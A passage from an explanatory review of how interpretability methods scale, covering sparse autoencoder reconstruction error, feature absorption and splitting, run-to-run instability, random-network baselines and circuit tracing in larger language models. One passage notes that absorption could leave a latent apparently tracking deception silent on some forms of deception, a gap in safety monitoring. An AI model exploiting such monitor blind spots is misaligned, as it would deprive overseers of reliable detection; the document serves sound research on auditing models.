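| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

With 16 million latents and k = 32, about 30% of the activation is missing, and two thirds of that is the floor. A dictionary 64 times larger would still miss about 25%. The last row is an extrapolation. The 16-million row slightly understates the error, because the formula describes fully trained dictionaries and the team lacked the computing power to finish training that one. The floor is a property of the fit, not a mathematical limit. A dictionary with a latent for every possible direction could rebuild any activation with one latent, but it would be as uninformative as the raw numbers.

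Gao and colleagues also compared subject models of different sizes. With k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Each doubling of the dictionary also removed a smaller proportion of the error than it did for smaller models.

This result fits the view that larger models detect more features in the same sentence. If a small model represents 40 features at a token and a large one represents 100, then 32 latents can cover most of the small model's features but only about a third of the large model's. In GPT-2 small, tokens later in a passage were also harder to reconstruct, and Gao and colleagues suspect this is because the residual stream holds more features by then. Their passages were only 64 tokens long, so the error on long documents is probably higher than the formula predicts.

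Replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-latent dictionary's imperfect reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On a more common scale, where 0% is the loss when the activations are replaced with zeros and 100% is the original loss, the same dictionary scores 98.2%. That score is weak evidence of a good reconstruction, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

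Both figures also overstate how much of the activation researchers understand. They include everything the dictionary's latents reconstruct, whether or not anyone can say what those latents mean, and Gao and colleagues found that many latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond cleanly to a single concept.

### What the floor might consist of

The error floor surprised Gao and colleagues, but they included it because their formula fitted substantially worse without it. They suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, the least structured being noise. They then trained dictionaries on random data with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. The error fell as dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2's real activations. Doubling the dictionary thus removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on GPT-2. Over the range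 of sizes that researchers can test, a 3% reduction per doubling looks much like a floor.

Curved features could have the same effect. SAEs represent each feature as a single direction with varying strength, but researchers have found that Mistral and Llama models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. A dictionary can cover a circle with separate latents pointing at different places on it. If one latent is active at a time, eight evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the circle's variance unexplained, and sixteen leave about 1.3%. So a circle needs extra latents but doesn't put a floor under the error. A curved surface with more dimensions needs many more. If it has D dimensions, the error with n latents falls roughly as n to the power −2/D, so when D is 20, doubling the number of latents removes only 7% of the error.

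The SAE itself may also add errors. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to tell these cases apart. They fitted a matrix B so that Bx predicts the error e = x − x̂ as closely as possible. They call Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error.

Suppose the dictionary has no latent for Lyon. Whenever a text mentions Lyon, the error contains the Lyon direction at full strength, and a linear map can read that strength from x, so the missing feature shows up as linear error. Now suppose the dictionary has a latent for Lyon, but the encoder gives it the wrong strength or also activates the latent for Marseille. The resulting error depends on which latents activate, which no linear function of x captures, so it shows up mostly as nonlinear error.

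Engels and colleagues applied this to publicly available dictionaries for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. They then compared dictionaries of different widths with about the same number of active latents. In one middle layer of each Gemma model, the linear part shrank as the dictionaries got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In the earlier and later layers they tested, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, although few dictionaries were available there.

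Larger dictionaries also had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's error at each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's errors well. If the error came mainly from rare concepts that a wider dictionary would pick up, the tokens with large errors should have differed more between dictionaries.

The two kinds of error behave differently in other tests as well:

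- Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately. The one for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for nonlinear error left 59% and had less interpretable latents.
- They added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the model. Both parts repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise that the model ignores.
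- They replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best latents for each activation. Total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

The last result weakens the simplest version of the Lyon explanation, in which the encoder chooses directions poorly. The problem may be the learned directions themselves, or activations that no sum of a few directions can match.

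The split is also less clean than the names make it sound. Engels and colleagues tested it on artificial activations made from an SAE's own latents, where they knew what was missing. Their estimates of the dense material in the activations and of the errors the SAE introduced correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method gave wrong answers even with no noise added. Its reliability therefore depends on real features being arranged more like SAE latents than like random vectors, which is plausible but unproven.

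### The same recipe on larger models

Comparing errors across subject models turns out to be treacherous. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that the usual error figure can hide most of what a dictionary misses. In many language models, a few tokens (often the first in a text) have enormous values in a few dimensions, which the model uses to give attention heads somewhere to rest. As a result, a single direction can account for 70–99.9% of all the variance in a middle layer. An SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly. If it accounts for a share w of the variance, then

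total error ≈ (1 − w) × error on everything else.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the activation, w, is 0.9989. Delisle and Tan's dictionary misses 33% of the rest, even though its total error is only 0.0004.

They used the same recipe to train dictionaries on ten models (64 active latents, with the dictionary four times as wide as the residual stream) and reported both kinds of error for nine of them. The Pythia models are the most useful to compare because they were trained on the same text. The last column is the rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

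| Subject model | Latents | Total error | Error outside the dominant direction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 2,048 | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.18 |
| Pythia 160M | 3,072 | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8,192 | 0.9% | 22.7% | 0.11 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16,384 | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 4.7% | 20.8% | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.08 |

Total error falls slightly as Pythia grows, but the error outside the dominant direction rises 2.5-fold over a hundredfold increase in parameters, even though the largest model's dictionary has eight times as many latents as the smallest's. Error is almost flat in Gemma 2, but the data cover only two sizes that are close together. In Pythia, the damage to predictions follows neither column. It falls up to 1.4 billion parameters and then more than doubles, so a larger unexplained share of the activation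 doesn't always mean worse predictions.

Part of the rise in SAE error across the Pythia models comes from the residual stream, which is eight times wider in the largest model than in the smallest. Because k stays at 64, the same number of latents has to describe a much longer vector. Delisle and Tan also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that uses the fixed set of directions in which the data vary most. With 64 directions besides the dominant one, PCA missed 34% of the remaining variance in the smallest Pythia and 74% in the largest. The SAE's error was between 34% and 38% of PCA's at every size. The dictionaries therefore kept nearly all their advantage over PCA, while the activations themselves became harder to summarise in 64 numbers.

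Training might also explain some of Pythia's rise. Every dictionary trained for the same number of steps on the same five million activations, but larger dictionaries take longer to converge. At the rates Gao and colleagues measured, eight times as many latents need roughly three and a half to four times as many tokens, so the largest Pythia's dictionary may be undertrained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that on Qwen3-8B, using 500 million activations instead of 5 million raised the share of loss recovered only from 98.4% to 98.9%. But that zero-based scale makes dictionaries look good, and the loss still missing fell by almost a third. Undertraining probably doesn't explain the full 2.5-fold rise.

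Published dictionaries show the same pattern. Delisle and Tan measured two from Gemma Scope, Google's set for Gemma 2, each with about 16,000 latents and from a middle layer. For the 2B model, 82 latents were active on average and the total error was 20.6%. For the 9B model, 127 were active and the total error was 18.1%. The larger model appears easier to explain only when the dominant direction is included. Outside that direction, its error was 28.2%, compared with 25.7% for the smaller model, despite the extra active latents.

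Differences in sparsity can mislead in the same way. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compared ready-made SAEs for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and found lower error on the larger models. The paper attributes this trend to sparsity, since a typical latent in the Gemma dictionary was active more than 100 times as often as one in the Pythia dictionary.

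Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 results probably avoid the first problem, because they scaled every activation to the same length before training, which prevents a few huge tokens from dominating. Delisle and Tan tested Gao and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 small and found that the error outside the dominant direction was only 3% higher than the total error.

### Whether dictionaries can keep pace

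Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2 allow a rough estimate of how fast dictionaries would have to grow. Doubling the dictionary from half its standard width lowered the error outside the dominant direction from 17.6% to 14.9%, a 15% reduction. Doubling it again lowered the error to 13.1%, a 12% reduction. If each further doubling also reduced the error by 12%, it would take about seven doublings to cancel the rise in error between the smallest and largest Pythia models. The largest model would then need about 2 million latents, a thousand times as many as the smallest, although it has only a hundred times as many parameters.

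This estimate applies a rate from one small model to another, so it could easily be off by a large factor. It is more likely too low than too high, because the gains were already shrinking in GPT-2, and Gao and colleagues found that they are smaller for larger subject models.

Instead of enlarging the dictionary, researchers can allow more active latents. In GPT-2, raising the number of active latents (k) from 64 to 128 removed 24% of the error, twice as much as doubling the dictionary did. At that rate, the largest Pythia model would need about 670 active latents to match the smallest one's error, but researchers would then have ten times as many latents to read at every token. This matches inneratom-ai's finding that larger models need more neurons per token.

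Public dictionaries have grown much more slowly than this. *Gemma Scope 2*, a set that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained on Gemma 3, covers models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its widest dictionaries have about a million latents for both the smallest and the largest model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. In its dense models, the dictionaries have 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives 32,000 for a 2B model and 80,000 for a 27B one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the assistant versions of Qwen3, up to 8B. None of these suites covers a model with 100 billion parameters or more, so they can't show what happens between the models that outsiders study and systems such as GPT-4. McDougall and colleagues say that measuring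 how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters, is still an open problem.

Better designs lower the error. Gao and colleagues found that TopK outperformed the older penalty-based SAEs by a margin that grew with dictionary size. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which frees latents for everything else. This cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other eight models with reported errors, and left between 11% and 28% unexplained. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions vary by similar amounts, helped Qwen slightly more but more than doubled its total error.

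For some of the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues added a final stage of training that also rewards the SAE for preserving the model's predictions. An SAE trained this way could leave as much of the activation unexplained as before while missing less of what the model uses. That would help someone who wants to explain outputs more than it would help an auditor, who also cares about information that the model holds but doesn't use on the training texts.

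Rankings of designs seem to carry over between models, at least for reconstruction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, found consistent trends in reconstruction between Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, although its tests of specific concepts gave quite different results on the two. But none of these improvements establishes that the error floor is lower, because each comparison covers a narrow range of dictionary sizes, where a lower error could come from a lower floor or from approaching the same floor faster. Distinguishing the two would require repeating Gao and colleagues' fit for each design on several sizes of subject model.

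## What happens to dictionary features as dictionaries grow

A low reconstruction error means that a dictionary's latents add up to roughly the right activation, but the latents could still be muddled or arbitrary. An auditor would want each latent to stand for one concept, and a second researcher repeating the work to find the same latents. Researchers have found many clear latents in large models, but the set they find changes with the size of the dictionary and even with the random seed used in training.

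### Latents in a production model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each one, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

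One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in every language the team tried, including Chinese, Greek and Russian. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When the team held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

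Another latent responded to errors in computer code, including division by zero and the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme. It did not respond to the same misspelling in walking directions. Forcing it to a high value made the model report an error in correct code. Forcing it to a strongly negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the bug.

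These latents are far more abstract than the ones Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model, some of which did little more than predict biology nouns after the word "the". This is the best evidence that a more capable model has better concepts to find, but the examples were hand-picked. For a fairer sample, Templeton and colleagues drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random and had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, explain each one and predict its activations. The latents scored much higher, although later work found neurons easier to interpret than the methods of the time suggested.

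The team checked whether the bridge was present when the latent was active. They had more trouble checking the reverse, whether the latent is active whenever its concept is present, and this turned out to be a weak point of SAEs in general.

### How rare a concept can be and still get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To find out which concepts get a latent, they took 100–200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

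The table applies this rule. The last column assumes a training corpus of a trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Rarest concept with an even chance of a latent | Mentions in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens | 970,000 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens | 370,000 |
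| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens | 85,000 |

Twelve million tokens is roughly 90 novels. A village mentioned once in a billion tokens would appear 1,000 times in the corpus, which might well be enough for a large model to learn where it is. But giving that village its own latent would take about a billion live latents, 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If each latent's concept must also appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the dictionary needs 85 times as much data. The computation required grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so it would rise about 7,000-fold.

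The number of live latents is uncertain. Templeton and colleagues classed a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens, but a concept that occurs once in 30 million tokens has a 72% chance of being absent from a sample that size. Some of the "dead" latents may represent rare concepts that didn't appear in the sample.

A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but a researcher who searched the dictionary for a single New York City latent would not find one. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that collecting them from every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

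### Splitting, and where model size comes in

As a dictionary grows, some of the extra latents divide an existing concept into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting, and others represent new concepts. The 1-million dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which had no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

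All three dictionaries decompose activations from the same layer of the same model, so the model's size cannot have caused the splitting. A larger dictionary divides the same activations more finely. Model size still matters, because a larger model represents more concepts, and the additional ones tend to be rarer. If a new model represents concepts ten times rarer than its predecessor did, the frequency rule implies that its dictionary needs ten times as many live latents to find them. A dictionary kept at the same size will find a smaller share of the model's concepts, and enlarging it will produce more splitting as well as more concepts.

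It is easy to confuse the effects of model size and dictionary size when comparing models, because researchers usually make the dictionary a fixed multiple of the residual stream's width. A large model's latents may then look more precise than a small model's only because there are more of them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the information in a larger dictionary is missing from a smaller one. It used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Its method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now included twice.

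In GPT-2, a latent in the larger dictionary was usually new if its direction had a cosine similarity below about 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) fell below this threshold when compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher on text that activated it than on other text. The remaining 879 resembled latents in the smaller dictionary. So doubling the dictionary produced new concepts and finer versions of old ones in roughly similar numbers, at least at this very small scale.

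### Latents that miss some of their cases

Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrower latents together cover everything the broad one did. In one Gemma 2 dictionary, a latent responds to tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with capital "L", and a researcher can easily use both. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a less visible problem. A latent in a Gemma 2 dictionary appeared to mean "starts with S" and responded to most such words, but not to "short", which activated a separate latent for that word instead.

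The model still had the information that "short" starts with S. The "short" latent's direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's. Since the "short" latent was about five times as active, it added roughly the same amount of that direction to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found that this latent helped the model name the word's first letter far more than any other latent did, and that the effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component. They call this feature absorption.

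Absorption happens because training rewards dictionaries for using few latents. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When feature 1 appeared only alongside feature 0, as "short" appears only alongside "starts with S", the SAE's first latent responded to feature 0 except when feature 1 was present, and its second latent represented both at once. This dictionary and one with a separate latent for each feature both rebuild the inputs perfectly, but the first uses 0.35 latents per input on average and the second uses 0.40.

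Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and each of these can take over some cases from a general one. Their measure is conservative because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. None of the SAE latents identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. Absorption is a problem for safety monitoring because a latent that seems to represent deception could stay inactive on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent, and the texts that most strongly activate the general latent would not reveal this.

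One remedy is a nested dictionary, also called a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few hundred, say, to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first few thousand, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

total error = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the chosen values of m. If "starts with S" comes early in the order and "short" comes late, the early group has to represent the S in "short" without any help, so the general latent has a reason to respond. The extra requirements have a price, because the full dictionary can at best match the reconstruction error of an ordinary one that has only a single goal.

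### Whether there is one correct list

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning that its latents are unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. Using stitching, they found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. To test whether latents could be broken into smaller parts, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

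The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Many entries closely matched latents in an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

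The sparsity reward may again be responsible. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with only one active, which increases the sparsity reward. The larger dictionary looks more precise but contains no more information. The Einstein example is less clear-cut, because a model could treat Einstein as a single concept and still give it a direction close to those of related concepts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They studied only two small models, and their largest dictionary had under 100,000 latents.

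Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They paired up the latents to maximize average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had good explanations, so a single training run leaves out interpretable concepts that appear in another.

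Llama's dictionary was four times as large, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap also falls as a dictionary grows on a fixed model, so the lower figure for Llama doesn't show that larger models have less stable features. Longer training raised the overlap, and SAEs that used the older sparsity penalty overlapped with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent in one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others, though most latents were either in nearly all the SAEs or in almost none. This average is much higher than the Pythia figure, probably in part because the dictionaries were half the size and a match required only similar decoder directions.

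The unstable latents mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable latents. They mostly responded to surface details of text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so different runs seem to divide that region differently. But averaging the damage from removal over ordinary text makes any rarely active latent look unimportant, and an auditor may care about those latents.

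Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the number of unstable latents. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. However, this method requires training several SAEs to get one. According to their review of other work, nested dictionaries also make SAEs more consistent from one run to the next.

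### Curved features that use up latents

Curved features, such as the circle for the days of the week, can each take up many latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would stop a growing dictionary from finding new concepts. (A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.)

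Their model treats training as a way of dividing N latents among features. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α means that frequencies drop off faster. If a feature has n latents, the error left on it is proportional to n^(−β), so a small β means that each extra latent helps only slightly but the gains never quite run out. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

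- If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If α is larger than β, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because one more latent on a common curve reduces the error more than a latent for a new but rare feature.

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.78, so a dictionary ten times larger finds about six times as many features. A single curved feature can reduce the number of features found much more if it is the most common one. In a simulation where α was 0.5 and every other feature needed only one latent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

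Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs behave this way. The 0.05 comes from SAEs they trained on artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which could absorb at least 10,000 latents. The 0.34 is one of two published exponents for how language models improve with size, and using it here is speculative. They also estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from public Gemma dictionaries. But the frequency slopes they measured were −0.57 to −0.74, which by their own formula would make α negative and put those dictionaries in the harmless case.

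The better evidence also points towards the harmless case. When the artificial features varied in strength as well as position, which is more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. If thousands of latents covered one surface, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues examined, at most about 100 latents had a neighbour that close, and in the one dictionary they checked in detail, those neighbours were all dead.

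### Random networks with good scores

Many claims that latents are clean rest on the same kind of automated explain-and-predict scores used for neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that the subject model learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. Some random versions kept the trained model's embeddings (the initial vector for each token), and others randomised those too. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent representation.

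Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then judged which highlighted tokens in a set of passages activated that latent. The control scored near chance. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, with similar reconstruction errors. One likely reason is that text consists of many distinct, rarely repeated items, and a random network preserves much of that structure in its activations. A latent that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to explain even if the network does nothing useful with the word.

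Scores rose with model size in the random networks as well as in the trained ones, so the increase doesn't show that larger models learn more legible features. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries caused the increase. Their dictionaries were 64 times as wide as the residual stream, so the smallest model had about 33,000 latents and the largest had 262,000, and narrower latents are easier to describe. The gap between trained and random networks also shrank with model size. It was clear at 70 million parameters, in line with the difference Bricken and colleagues had found in one-layer models, and much smaller at 6.9 billion.

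Heap and colleagues could separate trained from random networks by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it stayed low, and latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. So the trained models had richer latents, but the standard scores didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and one explainer, and they don't claim that SAEs fail on trained networks.

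This objection applies less to the steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, because they show a latent changing the model's answers in the way its description predicts, and a random network has no sensible answers to change. But Templeton and colleagues ran those experiments on a small number of chosen latents. Any claim about a typical latent has to rely on scores that cover latents in bulk, and those scores have to be compared with scores from a dictionary of the same size trained on a random network of the same size.

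## Tracing computations in larger models

Dictionaries and neuron descriptions list the parts a network uses but don't show how those parts combine to produce an answer, so researchers trace circuits to find out. They have done this for simple tasks in models with tens of billions of parameters, and models of different sizes often solve the same simple task in much the same way. But larger models use more components, and the most ambitious tracing method gave its developers useful insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

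### How researchers find a circuit

A model that reads "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". To find the components responsible, a researcher can use activation patching, as Lv and colleagues did for the capital of France. The researcher replaces a head's activations with those from a run on "The key on the cabinet". If this weakens the model's preference for "are", the head matters. Repeating this for every head and MLP produces a list of candidates.

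A component can raise the score of "are" directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Replacing the component's output and letting the rest of the model respond measures its total effect, while changing only the input to the model's final step measures its direct effect. The two effects can differ a lot, partly because later components sometimes compensate for a change.

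The researcher then tests whether the candidates are enough by themselves. Let m be the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is". Then

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)].

To measure the "circuit alone", the researcher replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages over many inputs. To measure "nothing", the researcher does the same to every component. If the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.85. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula for the model without the circuit. A good completeness score is close to 0, because a high score means that components outside the circuit can also perform the task.

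Patching components one at a time takes more runs as models grow. Newer methods use gradients to estimate the importance of every component in a fixed number of runs, which makes it practical to study large models but gives less accurate results.

### Multiple-choice answers in a 70-billion-parameter model

In 2023, most known circuits came from models about the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the standard methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to study how it answers exam-style questions by choosing A, B, C or D. The full-sized model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters did so 25% and 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. Only the largest of the three therefore had this computation, although Lieberum and colleagues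 suspected that smaller models fail mainly because such questions are rare in training data.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Of these components, 45, or 0.9%, supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct answer letter. When Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 together, they recovered most of the model's accuracy on the chosen topics. One group of heads moves information from the text of the correct answer to the final token. Another group, the "correct letter" heads, uses this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its score.

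Lieberum and colleagues were less successful at explaining what these heads represent. The correct letter heads choose where to attend by comparing vectors, and compressing those vectors to three dimensions did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's position in a list, such as "second option". The heads behaved as expected when the punctuation between options changed. But when random letters replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore rely partly on list position and partly on something specific to the letters A to D.

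The study also used only six topics on which Chinchilla did well. It explained how the model finds the letter for an answer but not the harder part, how the model works out which answer is correct. Within the circuit, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation.

### One task at several sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the same four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks included subject-verb agreement and identifying who receives something. For example, John and Mary go shopping, John hands over a drink, and the model has to continue with "Mary". For each model, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

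For the sentence about John and Mary, the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has three steps. Early heads detect that "John" appears twice, a second group passes this information to the final token, and there some heads copy "Mary" while others lower the score of the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the same steps mattered in the larger models by disabling the relevant heads and comparing the effect with that of disabling everything that could feed the same step. The relevant heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the total effect, and more than 70% for the last step. One type of early head was missing from the 160-million-parameter circuit but present in the others.

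However, larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. All but the smallest model ended up about equally good at these tasks, so the larger models used more components to get roughly the same result. The extra components may simply share the work. In the 160-million-parameter model, heads gained and lost roles during training, but others took over and the overall method stayed the same.

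A study of a small model can therefore provide a good outline of how a larger one does the same simple task, but not which components it uses. The outline could also be incomplete, because a score just above 50% leaves room for a second mechanism that only the larger model has. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow more varied solutions.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

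Heads and MLPs are large components that do many different jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with something easier to read, a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output instead of rebuilding its own input. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

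aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ), ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ.

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ is the list of latent activations, ŷₗ is the predicted value of the MLP's real output yₗ, and E and D are learned matrices. Substituting these predictions for the MLPs' outputs produces a replacement model. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time. This test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

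To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term, yₗ − ŷₗ, at every layer and token, and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms supply whatever the latents miss.

With those quantities fixed, each latent's input (before its threshold) is a sum of contributions. A latent s with activation aₛ contributes aₛ × w to a later latent, where w is the strength of the connection between them. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the latents, to the output. Suppose a latent for "say Austin" receives 3 from latents about Texas, 1 from latents about capitals and 1 from an error term. The graph then can't show where a fifth of its input came from. Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so the researchers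 keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

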